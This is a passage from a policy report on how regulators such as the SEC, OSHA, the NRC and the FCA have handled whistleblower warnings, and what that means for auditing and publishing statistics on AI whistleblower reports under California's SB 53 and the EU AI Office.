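Lochridge never contacted the Coast Guard directly. More than 20 submersible specialists shared his worries in 2018, but they wrote to Rush about them. If the engineer in San Francisco were fired and filed only a retaliation claim, her safety information could likewise reach only the officials who decide why she was fired. She should send it separately to the agency that can examine the model.

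The Board made 17 safety recommendations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). One was for a written agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA on who does what when a seafarer complains, gCaptain reported. The agencies had already improved their communication before the report came out, according to The Maritime Executive.

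### Theranos, where inspectors came within days

Theranos, a California company, claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. In September 2015, Erika Cheung, a former employee of its laboratory, wrote to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) describing unreliable results and mishandled quality checks. CMS inspectors arrived at the laboratory within days. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that some of its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy, and that July it revoked the laboratory's certificate.

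CMS had several advantages over the agencies in the other cases. It licensed the laboratory, so its responsibility was clear. Its inspectors understood blood testing and could compare Cheung's account with the laboratory's own quality-control records on site, without first deciding whether to trust her or whether the company's famous directors could have been fooled.

Her letter may not have been the only reason the agency acted. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter was already investigating Theranos, and an agency may move faster when it expects press coverage of its own conduct. In 2014 another employee, Tyler Shultz, had written under a false name to New York's laboratory regulators about similar practices, and they took no visible action for more than a year.

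### Which explanations survive hindsight

The best-supported explanation is that nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the warning. The FDA had not settled who handled whistleblower complaints, and OSHA wrote to an officer who had changed duties. In Germany, BaFin and FREP disagreed about what each could do when they suspected fraud. An auditor could have found all these weaknesses in a routine audit, before anyone knew how the cases would end.

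Lost referrals are a closely related problem, and California runs a similar risk because it sends insiders' reports to one office and companies' reports to another. Agencies could take the simple precaution of treating a referral as unfinished until the receiving office confirms that it has the report. If OSHA had done this, its investigator would have noticed within a week or two that the Coast Guard had not responded.

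A lack of expertise explains much of the regulatory failure in the Madoff case but much less in the Wirecard case. The FREP team that examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts had an average of 26.5 years' experience, and ESMA judged both German bodies adequately staffed. Experts can still examine the wrong thing or wait for someone else's report. Understaffing was clearly a cause only at OSHA.

Officials in both the Madoff and Wirecard cases accepted answers they should have checked. One possible explanation is deference to respected firms, since Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees and Wirecard was a rare German technology success. Another is inexperience, since inexperienced examiners might accept a confident answer from anybody. To show that deference was the cause, a researcher would have to compare how the same staff treated obscure firms, which an inquiry into one company can't do.

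Unclear jurisdiction mattered most in the *Titan* case, and it is the cause most likely to recur with AI. The engineer's colleague, who is reporting a dangerous model that breaks no law, could write to the right office, reach an expert and still be told that nobody has the power to act.

The explanation that regulators distrusted the messenger is the most prone to hindsight bias, because most alarming reports are wrong. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which ten describe a real impending disaster. A red flag appears in nine of those ten and in 5% of the rest. The agency will see the flag in about 509 reports, and fewer than 2% of them will be true. An inquiry that later studies only the nine true reports will find the flag obvious, even though the official who saw all 509 had good reason to doubt each one.

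She would still have been wrong to close the reports because of that doubt alone if she could have checked them quickly. At two hours each, checking all 509 reports with an outside party would take one person about seven months and could expose nine disasters. Staff could have called the Depository Trust Company about Madoff even if they believed nothing Markopolos wrote.

The engineer's report of a skipped test is harder to check this way because only her employer has the records. An agency could create an outside record in advance by requiring developers to file the date and result of each promised test with a third party. An official could then look up the March test before deciding whether to believe her.

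## Audits and inspector-general reviews of how reports are handled

A routine audit can find a lost email or an unanswered referral before a disaster exposes it. It is also less prone to hindsight bias, because auditors usually choose files without knowing which reports will prove important. In US federal agencies, most of this work is done by the inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to both Congress and the agency's head.

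### How an auditor tests the handling of reports

An auditor examining how the California Attorney General's office treated reports from AI workers first needs a list of every report that arrived. The office's case records won't include reports that nobody logged, so she should compare them with the mailroom's register, the email inbox and the hotline's call records. She then takes a random sample of closed files and tests each one.

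| Test | What the auditor does with the engineer's file | A fault she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Compares the date the report arrived with the date somebody opened it | It waited four months |
| Completeness | Looks for an interview, the evidence and a reason for closing the case | Nobody called the engineer |
| Repeated triage | Gives the report to an experienced official who doesn't know the first decision | The second reader would have kept it open |
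| Referral | Asks the receiving office when it got the report and what it did | Nobody there has heard of it |

An auditor could check how quickly a German authority handled reports against the deadlines in Article 11. Speed is a weaker test in California because SB 53 sets no deadline.

A random sample works well for measuring common faults. If half of 100 sampled files lack an interview with the whistleblower, the true share among all files is probably between 40% and 60%. Rare faults are harder to catch. If an agency lost one report in a thousand, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including a lost report. An auditor has to compare the sending office's full list of referrals with the receiving office's full list to find the lost ones.

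When a second reader repeats the triage, some of the agreement can be due to chance. If the agency and the second reader each close 80% of reports, they would agree on 68% of the files even if both chose at random, so agreement on 85% is only 17 percentage points better than chance.

### Tips that never reached the SEC's database

*The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021), by the SEC Office of Inspector General, evaluates the SEC's management of the existing programme and its plans for a new tips database, and makes five recommendations. Rebecca Sharek, the office's head of audits, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Rebecca L. Sharek* (2023) that managers had acted on the recommendations and were working on the new system. All five recommendations were closed by September 2025, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report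 to Congress* (2025).

SEC staff who receive a possible fraud report must enter it in the database or pass it to someone who will. In related work that year, auditors reviewed 3,303 matters that investors had brought to the Office of Investor Education and Advocacy and found two that staff had failed to transfer. That is a very low failure rate, and a random sample of 100 would probably have missed both.

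The office of the SEC's ombudsman, who helps investors deal with the agency, received more than 300 reports of possible fraud or other violations in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022). Auditors could not explain the gap between that number and the number of tips she had filed. She had told nearly all the callers to file their own tips. When investigators asked about the gap, she produced a spreadsheet of 14 tips, but the inspector general concluded that ten of them had nothing to do with her office. Bloomberg Law could not reach her for comment.

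Some callers may have followed the ombudsman's advice, so nobody knows how many warnings the SEC lost. Sampling closed tips would not have exposed the problem, because the missing reports had no files to sample. The auditors found it because she had published her own count of the people who contacted her.

An earlier review examined whether the SEC responded promptly to whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's award programme, required the inspector general to conduct it, according to FindKnowDo's *OIG Report*. The 2013 evaluation found that 84% of tips received a preliminary review within a day and that staff took 31 days to decide on no further action, according to The Wallace Law Firm (2013). Those figures are impressive, but they don't show whether staff assessed the tips carefully.

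Auditors may now learn even less from how quickly the SEC handles tips because, as Sharek described, the agency has introduced analytics and automation to help sort them. An auditor who repeats triage decisions should therefore include tips that the software ranked low, since staff may have looked at those only briefly.

### The SEC's award programme and a leak of names

In December 2022, the SEC's inspector general published an audit of the agency's whistleblower programme covering fiscal years 2017 to 2021. In a sample of awards from 2021, the auditors found that the SEC had paid the right people the right amounts. Whistleblowers still waited more than a year on average for a final award decision, down from nearly four years before late 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022).

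The auditors also found that the committee recommending awards had no quorum rule and had approved some decisions when more than half its members were absent or had stepped aside. Staff did not always answer hotline voicemails promptly, and they kept too few records to show how long callers had waited. They had also sometimes failed to tell whistleblowers whose information had helped that the period for claiming an award had begun, so a whistleblower could lose a large sum without learning that she had been eligible.

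SEC managers accepted all eight recommendations, and none remained open in September 2025. An inspector general closes a recommendation after checking that the agency has taken the promised step. Adopting a new voicemail procedure can be enough to close one, but only another audit would show whether staff still follow the procedure two years later.

Inspectors general also investigate individual employees, which can reveal faults that a sample of files would miss. In 2025, the SEC's inspector general reported that an enforcement attorney had sent more than 500 emails containing confidential information between his work and personal accounts over four years. Some of the emails named whistleblowers. He had taken more than a dozen training courses, and colleagues had counselled him at least five times about the rules. He retired during the investigation. An auditor who checked only whether the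 SEC trained its staff in confidentiality would have found no problem.

### OSHA's delays across three audits

OSHA receives complaints from workers about hazards and, separately, about employers who punished them for speaking up. The Labor Department's inspector general has audited how OSHA handles both.

The average time to close a retaliation case rose from 150 days in a 2010 audit to 238 days in a 2015 audit and 279 days in early 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Most of the extra complaints during the pandemic fell under a law that allows 90 days, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. OSHA's whistleblower programme had meanwhile shrunk from 126 employees to 120.

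The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's 2020 audit, *COVID-19*, made three recommendations. One, to fill five vacant investigator posts, is now marked as closed, as is at least one of the others. But five more investigators would have added only about 4% to the staff, at a time when the average case was taking three times as long as the law allowed. Auditors can document a staff shortage repeatedly, but they can't increase the agency's budget.

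A whistleblower's allegations of misconduct in OSHA's western region, which includes California, prompted another audit. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) tested a sample of complaints from October 2010 to September 2018, interviewed staff, and reviewed 15 cases and 77 allegations that the whistleblower supplied. It found no misconduct, but 96% of the sampled investigations lacked at least one essential element, and 88% missed their legal deadline, by an average of 634 days, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*.

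The second figure is more damning because a worker who lost his job and waited almost two years past the deadline was harmed by the delay, whatever the investigation found. An investigation fails the completeness test if a single element is missing, so many of the 96% that failed may still have reached the right result.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023) examined how OSHA handles hazard complaints. Complaints and referrals accounted for slightly more than 40% of OSHA's inspections in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and one complainant was worried that inspectors ignored what complainants and witnesses told them. In a random sample of 100 inspections, OSHA had not interviewed the complainant in half and had no witness statements in 37%, according to AIHA's *OSHA, Inspector General Disagree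 on Recommended Improvements to Agency's Process* (2023).

OSHA generally disagreed with the three recommendations but accepted that it could improve its documentation, customer service and training. It may have been right in some cases, since an inspector who finds a machine without a guard hardly needs an interview to prove it, and an anonymous complainant may be impossible to reach. The missing interviews matter more when the hazard comes and goes. If an inspector had handled the nuclear technician's concern about a skipped generator test without calling him, she might have seen a working generator and closed the case.

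### The Gloster report on London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold bonds to British savers and collapsed in January 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, investigated how the FCA had supervised it. In her December 2020 report, she traced nearly five years of warnings through the regulator.

The firm had FCA authorisation but did not need it to sell its own bonds. Gloster found that FCA staff paid too little attention to business outside their formal remit, even when an authorised firm was using its status to reassure customers. A financial adviser had warned the FCA about the firm in 2015. Members of the public later called to report suspicions of fraud, but call handlers failed to pass some of these reports to people who could act on them, and some callers came away reassured. Gloster concluded that the FCA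 had not supervised the firm effectively.

Most of the callers were not whistleblowers, because they had not learned of the problem through work. But a regulator that can't get a customer's suspicion from its call centre to a supervisor will probably have the same trouble with an insider's. The question of whether a report falls within an agency's remit also came up with the engineer's colleague, whose model breaks no law.

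Gloster made nine recommendations to the FCA and four to the Treasury, covering the training of call handlers and the treatment of firms' unregulated business, among other things. The FCA apologised and accepted all nine. It was still making these changes when the dissatisfied whistleblowers in its 2022 survey contacted it, so their answers are weak evidence about whether the changes worked.

Her investigation went much deeper than an ordinary audit because she could follow one firm's file from desk to desk. It began after a collapse, as the inquiries into Madoff and Wirecard did. A sample of calls to the FCA concerning a hundred firms would have shown whether the mishandling was common.

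### Reviews on a fixed schedule

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit, Evaluation, and Other Reports* lists work on tips and whistleblowers in 2013, 2015, 2017, 2021 and 2022, and none from then through September 2025. No audit of tip handling was under way at that point, although the SEC had lost many of its staff that year and an agency is most likely to start missing reports after a change like that.

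GAO says Congress requires it to review the SEC's supervisory controls and staff procedures at least every three years. In its latest review, *Securities and Exchange Commission*, GAO found that two divisions could strengthen how they assess their own controls, and the SEC agreed to make the changes. The review examined how the SEC checks its own controls, so the SEC could mishandle an individual tip without affecting the result.

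Article 14 of the EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires national authorities to review their procedures for receiving and following up reports at least every three years. They must consider their own experience and that of other authorities, and adapt their procedures accordingly. An authority that began this work at the Directive's December 2021 deadline should have finished its first review by December 2024.

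The duty is light because Article 14 doesn't require an outside reviewer, a sample of files or a published result. An authority could comply by meeting to discuss its procedures and revising a form. Like the Directive's other duties, this one binds national authorities but probably not the AI Office. The best part of Article 14 is the instruction to learn from other authorities. A German authority that has never received a report about an AI model could find out how Irish or French authorities handled theirs.

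The NRC assesses the offices that handle allegations every two years. Its directive requires each office to keep current, accurate information on every allegation in a central database, which makes these assessments easier. The NRC also periodically assesses how well state regulators have handled the concerns it refers to them. Few agencies in this field have such a duty, and nobody is required to check what happened to the calls that California's hotline refers.

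Internal reviewers know the work and can correct a mistake within days. But they may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues, and they tend to share their office's assumptions about which reports deserve attention. Outside auditors are freer to criticise but review the work less often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspector general is independent of the staff whose work it audits, but if they can't agree on how to fix a problem, the dispute can go to the NRC's chairman, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

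Between October 2025 and March 2026, that office issued two reports on the NRC, one on its accounts and one on its main management challenges. Neither was an audit of the allegation programme. The reorganisation that split up the NRC's allegations staff ended in September 2026, so 2027 would be a good time for such an audit. An auditor could compare how long the two new groups take to bring a concern to a review board, and whether they reach similar decisions on similar concerns.

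### Whether a closed technical case was closed correctly

Auditors can easily find late letters by checking their dates against the deadline. They have far more trouble judging whether officials were right about the model, which is the question that matters most to the engineer who filed the report.

Suppose the Attorney General's office closed a whistleblower's case because the company had run the cyberattack test under another name. The file contains an interview, the company's records and a clear closing letter, all completed on time. An auditor trained in public administration would probably pass it. To ask whether the test covered the right version of the model, the auditor would need to know how much a model can change between versions.

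One remedy is to have independent experts reinvestigate a few closed cases, starting from the evidence. If each case took two experts a week, ten cases would take twenty person-weeks. An agency with few reports could manage that, and for one with many it would be a good use of money. The agency would have to keep test records, and where possible a copy of the model, after closing a case so that the experts could examine the same evidence.

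An auditor could save work by sending the closing explanation to the whistleblowers in the sample and inviting them to point out factual mistakes. Some would complain about any unfavourable result, but the engineer could identify the wrong version number in one line.

Two competent evaluators can look at the same score and disagree about whether the model is dangerous, so an official wasn't necessarily careless just because a reviewer reaches a different conclusion. It is more worrying if reviewers keep disagreeing in the same direction, for example by reopening cases that the agency closed after accepting a company's explanation.

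### Who could audit California's Attorney General and the AI Office

The California State Auditor, who is independent of the Governor and the Attorney General, could examine how the Attorney General's office handles AI reports. These audits usually start when a legislator requests one and the Joint Legislative Audit Committee approves it. State law gives the auditor access to confidential records, so she could review employees' reports even though they are exempt from public disclosure.

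An auditor could also count the unread reports, which the Attorney General's yearly summary can leave out. There may be only a few dozen reports, so the auditor could read every file instead of a sample. The auditor would have to describe them carefully, because the details of one case might let a company recognise the employee who reported it.

The State Auditor cannot force the Attorney General to accept her recommendations. Agencies normally have to report their progress to her after 60 days, six months and a year, and she publishes her assessment of it. An elected official may take that assessment seriously, particularly if the legislators who read it also decide his budget.

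The European Ombudsman could look into a complaint that the AI Office had missed its promised three-month deadline, or open an inquiry on her own initiative into how the office treats whistleblowers. She can inspect the Commission's files. The European Court of Auditors, which chooses its own subjects, is better placed to examine resources, such as whether three people can handle the reports. It published an audit of the Commission's efforts to promote investment in AI in 2024, before the whistleblower tool existed.

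Neither the Ombudsman nor the Court can order the AI Office to reopen a case. The Berlin colleague would get a faster answer from the Ombudsman, since the Court's audits often take more than a year, but the Ombudsman's inquiry would probably concern how the office treated him. He would still need somebody who could test the model to learn whether the office was right about it.

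## Published statistics on whistleblower reports

Years can pass between audits of an agency. In the meantime, outsiders have to rely mostly on the agency's own published figures to judge how it treats whistleblowers.

### What California's Attorney General must count

SB 53's reporting duty appears in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which requires the Attorney General to produce a report every year "beginning January 1, 2027" but sets no date by which he must finish it. By contrast, the state's Department of Technology must complete its own work under the same section "on or before January 1, 2027", so the Attorney General could probably deliver his first report at any time that year.

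The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees under SB 53 that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous edition. This would include the San Francisco engineer's report, but not the one from the programmer who noticed the same empty slot and used the general whistleblower statute.

SB 53 does not define "reviewed". The office might count the engineer's report as reviewed once somebody has opened it, or only after deciding what to do about it. Suppose 12 reports arrive in a year, and by December staff have decided what to do about seven, opened two more and left three unread. The office could publish a total of seven or nine, and readers would not know about the other reports.

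The Attorney General must leave out anything that another law forbids him to disclose or that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety, or national security. These exclusions would rarely stop him from stating how long reports were pending or how many led to an investigation, but the section requires neither figure, and a single sentence with one number might satisfy it.

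He must send the report to the Legislature and the Governor. The section does not separately require him to publish it, although reports to the Legislature are normally public.

If the office published only a total, and that total were zero, the engineer would still know that nobody had reviewed her report, or that the office did not consider her a covered employee.

### What other authorities disclose

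The older systems disclose more, but their figures reveal little about speed.

| Authority | Reports received | Outcomes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Only those he has reviewed | Not required | Not required |
| NRC | Yes, by plant | Substantiated cases, and those that led to regulatory action | Open cases, but no response times |
| SEC | Yes | Awards and denials, but not what happened to other tips | No response times in the 2025 report |
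| British prescribed persons | Yes | Number that led to further action, with a summary | Not required |
| EU member states | If available centrally | Investigations, proceedings and their results, if available centrally | Not required |

British regulators must also describe how disclosures affected their work. "Further action" can mean anything from a telephone call to a prosecution, so two regulators reporting the same percentage may have treated whistleblowers very differently. Comparing two of a regulator's figures is sometimes more informative. For example, the FCA received 1,375 reports in the year to March 2026 and closed 1,252 cases, so its backlog grew by 123 if each report became one case.

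Under Article 27 of the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, member states send the Commission yearly figures on reports to national authorities, the investigations and proceedings that followed, and their outcomes. They also send estimates of the financial damage and the money recovered, where known. The duty covers only figures available at a central level, so a country whose authorities all keep separate records may have little to send. Article 27 does not require figures on how often authorities met the deadlines in Article 11, though this would be one of the easiest things to check. The financial figures suit fraud better than AI safety, because a skipped test that has not yet hurt anyone would not add to them.

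The NRC publishes the most detailed statistics. Its *Statistics on Allegations* (2025) links to six tables that the agency updates monthly. They cover allegations from all outside sources, allegations from people on site, discrimination complaints, open cases, substantiated cases, and substantiated cases that led to a regulatory response. The last two tables let a reader distinguish between allegations the NRC did not substantiate and those it substantiated but did not act on.

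### Two nuclear plants with the same warning sign

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, about 3% fewer than in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Although the national total fell, allegations from people on site rose from four to 20 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida and from three to 11 at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois.

Larger plants tend to generate more allegations, so the NRC adjusts for size when deciding which plants to examine. The median plant had three allegations in 2024. A plant with two reactors, like these two, qualifies for a closer look if it has more than three times the median, which in 2024 meant more than nine allegations. The threshold is 2.25 times the median for a plant with one reactor and 4.5 times for a plant with three.

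At Saint Lucie, a team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Inspectors at Quad Cities spoke to 179 people and concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns. The two counts alone would not have shown which plant had staff who were unwilling to raise concerns.

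A falling count is just as hard to interpret. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which covers January 2022 to June 2026, shows 21 allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources in 2024 and only three in 2025. The managers may have improved, or workers may have stopped expecting the NRC to help. The first explanation is more likely, because inspectors interviewed 29 people there in March 2025 and found no new problems with the safety culture.

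The same table shows allegations about the Palisades plant in Michigan rising from three in 2024 to eight in 2025, with another six in the first half of 2026. The rise may reflect more people on site, since the owner has been restarting the plant after a shutdown. Five allegations about Palisades were still open as of June 2026, according to NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

If several employees of one developer sent it reports within a few months, an AI agency could likewise visit and interview staff, although it would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to enter the premises.

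### What a substantiation rate measures

In 2024 the NRC substantiated 18% of closed cases about reactors and 39% of concerns about materials licensees, which include fuel factories, hospitals and sellers of products with radioactive parts. The five-year averages were about 22% and 47%.

The difference could exist even if reactor workers are just as truthful. Some materials concerns are probably easy to prove. Many recent ones came from consumers who saw radioactive products for sale online, and an inspector can look up the listing. A reactor worker's account of what a manager said in a meeting is much harder to confirm. An agency can also have a low rate because its investigators give up too soon, or because companies fix the obvious problems themselves and only the doubtful ones reach the regulator.

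Not all of the NRC's allegations come from whistleblowers. In 2024, companies reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns. They often report after starting an investigation of their own staff, so these concerns may well be better documented than those from anonymous callers.

The substantiation rate for discrimination complaints can mislead when cases are unfinished. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the complaints it received in 2024, but most of those that met the initial test for an investigation were still open. Of those that met the test and had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. Complaints that workers settle with their employers may also never be counted as substantiated.

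A substantiation rate also means very little when an agency receives few reports. If California's Attorney General closed five cases, the rate would be 20% with one substantiated and 40% with two.

### Two people who sent nearly half the SEC's tips

The SEC's count of whistleblower tips rose about 8%, from about 24,980 in fiscal year 2024 to about 27,000 in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, according to a footnote in the SEC's 2025 report. Without their tips, the count rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000.

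| Source of tips | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14,000 | 12,000 | −14% |
| Everyone else | 10,980 | 15,000 | +37% |
| Total | 24,980 | 27,000 | +8% |

Excluding tips from those two people, the number of tips rose by more than a third, though this is approximate because the SEC rounds its figures. If it rounded both 2025 figures to the nearest thousand, the rise could be as low as 28% or well above 40%. Either way, the total doesn't show the large increase in tips from everyone else, which came in a year when the agency was also losing staff.

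The same two people may distort other figures. Whistleblowers categorize their own tips, and in 2025 they labelled 28% (about 7,600) as market manipulation and 27% (about 7,300) as offering fraud, in which someone sells investments dishonestly. If the SEC included the two people's 12,000 tips in this breakdown, those tips could account for most of both categories.

Repeated tips from the same person would be much less misleading if agencies published the number of separate senders beside the number of tips. The number of tips measures workload, since staff must read the repeated ones too, but the number of senders is a better guide to how many people are coming forward.

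The SEC also publishes a much larger figure that includes ordinary complaints from investors and referrals from other bodies. It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to its announcement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About half were tips filed under the whistleblower programme.

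The two counts are easy to confuse. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* calls all 53,753 "whistleblower tips, complaints, and referrals" and gives the figure of 27,000 in the next sentence. Comparing 53,753 with the previous year's 24,980 would wrongly suggest that whistleblowing had more than doubled.

Smoak's headline about the SEC's 2026 whistleblower report, that awards more than doubled, is true of the money awarded, which rose from about $60 million to more than $158 million. The number of people who received awards grew by only about a third, from 48 to 65.

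Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action in fiscal 2025. This was the first time the agency had disclosed such a figure. In its announcement, the SEC did not say how many of those matters began with a whistleblower, or how many closed for lack of evidence and how many for lack of staff.

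### How targets distort the work

An agency that expects outsiders to judge it by a number has a reason to improve that number even if its work does not improve. The SEC's current leaders accuse their predecessors of this. In its fiscal 2025 results, the SEC (2026) said it had misapplied resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". It objected to 95 actions brought since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep employees' messages, and the penalties in those actions totaled $2.3 billion. The current Commission says these cases showed a "bias for volume" and involved no direct harm to investors.

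The criticism is disputable, since investigators may need those messages to prove a fraud. The present leaders also have a reason to play down the numbers. According to WilmerHale, SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in 2026. When the SEC (2026) announced the latest figure, it quoted its chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that enforcement actions and financial remedies were not "the only or most telling measures". He may be right, but an agency that rejects the usual measures should offer others that outsiders can check.

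Dollar totals make especially poor targets because one case can dominate them. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, including $14.9 billion from a single old Ponzi scheme. The 2026 total was about $1.1 billion, or 94% lower. The drop was about 68% after adjusting both years for that scheme and for sums that courts had already ordered in other proceedings.

An office that handles AI reports could game its figures in less obvious ways. If it had to close 90% of cases within 30 days, staff could close the engineer's report for lack of evidence without asking her company for any. If it had to substantiate half its cases, they could concentrate on reports of missing web pages, which anyone can confirm, and avoid the report from the colleague whose model broke into a simulated power grid. A target for acknowledging reports is safer, because even if the office met it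 with an automatic email, the whistleblower would still learn that her report had arrived.

Staff can also change the total by changing what they count. One NRC allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns. In 2024 the number of allegations fell by 3% and the number of concerns by 12%. An agency that could switch between the two measures each year could usually find an accurate figure that suited it, so it should choose a definition in advance and keep to it.

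The best protection is to publish evidence of how well reports were handled alongside the counts. In 2024, review teams examined how 13 states had handled allegations about users of radioactive material, and read the files on 85 of the 182 allegations those states had received. They concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately, and had generally told whistleblowers the outcome when their identities were known. The NRC carries out these reviews with its state partners, so the reviewers may be sympathetic to the people they assess. Even so, their findings are better evidence of how officials treated whistleblowers than the number of allegations is.

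### Anonymity when there are only a few companies

Removing names from a report hides a whistleblower from the public more easily than from her employer.

Suppose the Attorney General discloses that he reviewed one report in 2026, about a skipped safety test. If the law covers only a handful of companies, the one that skipped a test will know the report is about it and can start looking for the engineer who filed it, even though the Attorney General named neither the company nor the engineer.

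Readers can also work out figures that an agency has withheld. If the office reports nine cases in total, lists eight as concerning broken safety frameworks and leaves the only other category blank, readers can subtract to find that the blank category contains one case. Statistical agencies often suppress numbers below a threshold such as five. They then have to suppress a second number, or publish a less precise total, so that nobody can work out the first.

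The NRC withholds some figures to make it harder for companies to identify who made an allegation. It publishes no statistics on individual materials licensees other than fuel facilities, because most have few workers and few allegations. It treats contractors and suppliers the same way. For reactors, which have far larger workforces, it publishes counts as low as one.

Workforce size would be a poor guide to how many people at an AI company could report a particular problem. A developer may employ thousands of people, of whom only six know about a failed evaluation.

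Even at a large site, published details can help identify a whistleblower. In its account of Quad Cities, the NRC reports that one anonymous person complained that workers were afraid to speak up, and gives the quarter in which the complaint arrived. A manager who had heard the same complaint from someone that summer might correctly guess who filed it.

SB 53 therefore gives the Attorney General a sound reason to avoid describing individual cases, but much less reason to withhold figures on his own office's work. If he disclosed that staff took an average of 19 days to assess a report, no company could use that figure to work out who had sent a report or what it was about.

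### Figures that would let outsiders judge an office

Suppose an office that handles AI whistleblower reports received 40 over two years, then published the following statistics. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Figure | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40, from 31 people | Whether a few people account for the total |
| Acknowledged within seven days | 38 | Whether reports go missing on arrival |
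| Assessed within 30 days | 29 | Whether someone reads them promptly |
| Closed with a finding | 6 substantiated, 8 not substantiated | How often the office established the facts |
| Closed without a finding | 5 for lack of evidence, 4 for lack of legal power, 2 referred | Why the office stopped |
| Still open | 15, of which 3 never assessed | Whether a backlog is growing |
| Closed files that outside experts rechecked | 10, with 2 decisions changed | Whether the office was right |

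The office could publish three different substantiation rates from this table. The six substantiated cases are 15% of all reports, 24% of the 25 closed ones and 43% of the 14 in which the office reached a finding. Readers who have the raw numbers can calculate whichever rate answers their question, and can tell if the office changes its method the following year.

The three reports that nobody assessed are the most serious figure in the table. The four that the office closed for lack of legal power would interest lawmakers most, because they would show how often employees report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The office should count unconfirmed referrals as open cases. Otherwise, staff could improve their figures by forwarding difficult cases.

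Two changed decisions out of ten are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they are worth publishing with a general description of what went wrong, such as accepting a test of an earlier version of a model.

The table contains no company names or subjects, but several of its numbers are below five. That is probably acceptable for 40 reports about half a dozen companies. It would be riskier in California if only four or five people submitted reports each year. In that case, the Attorney General could publish the first three rows and the number of unassessed reports annually, and withhold the outcomes until there were several years' worth to combine.

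With this delay, legislators might not learn until 2029 that the office had been turning away credible warnings for lack of power. The Attorney General could choose to pass individual reports to legislators before then.
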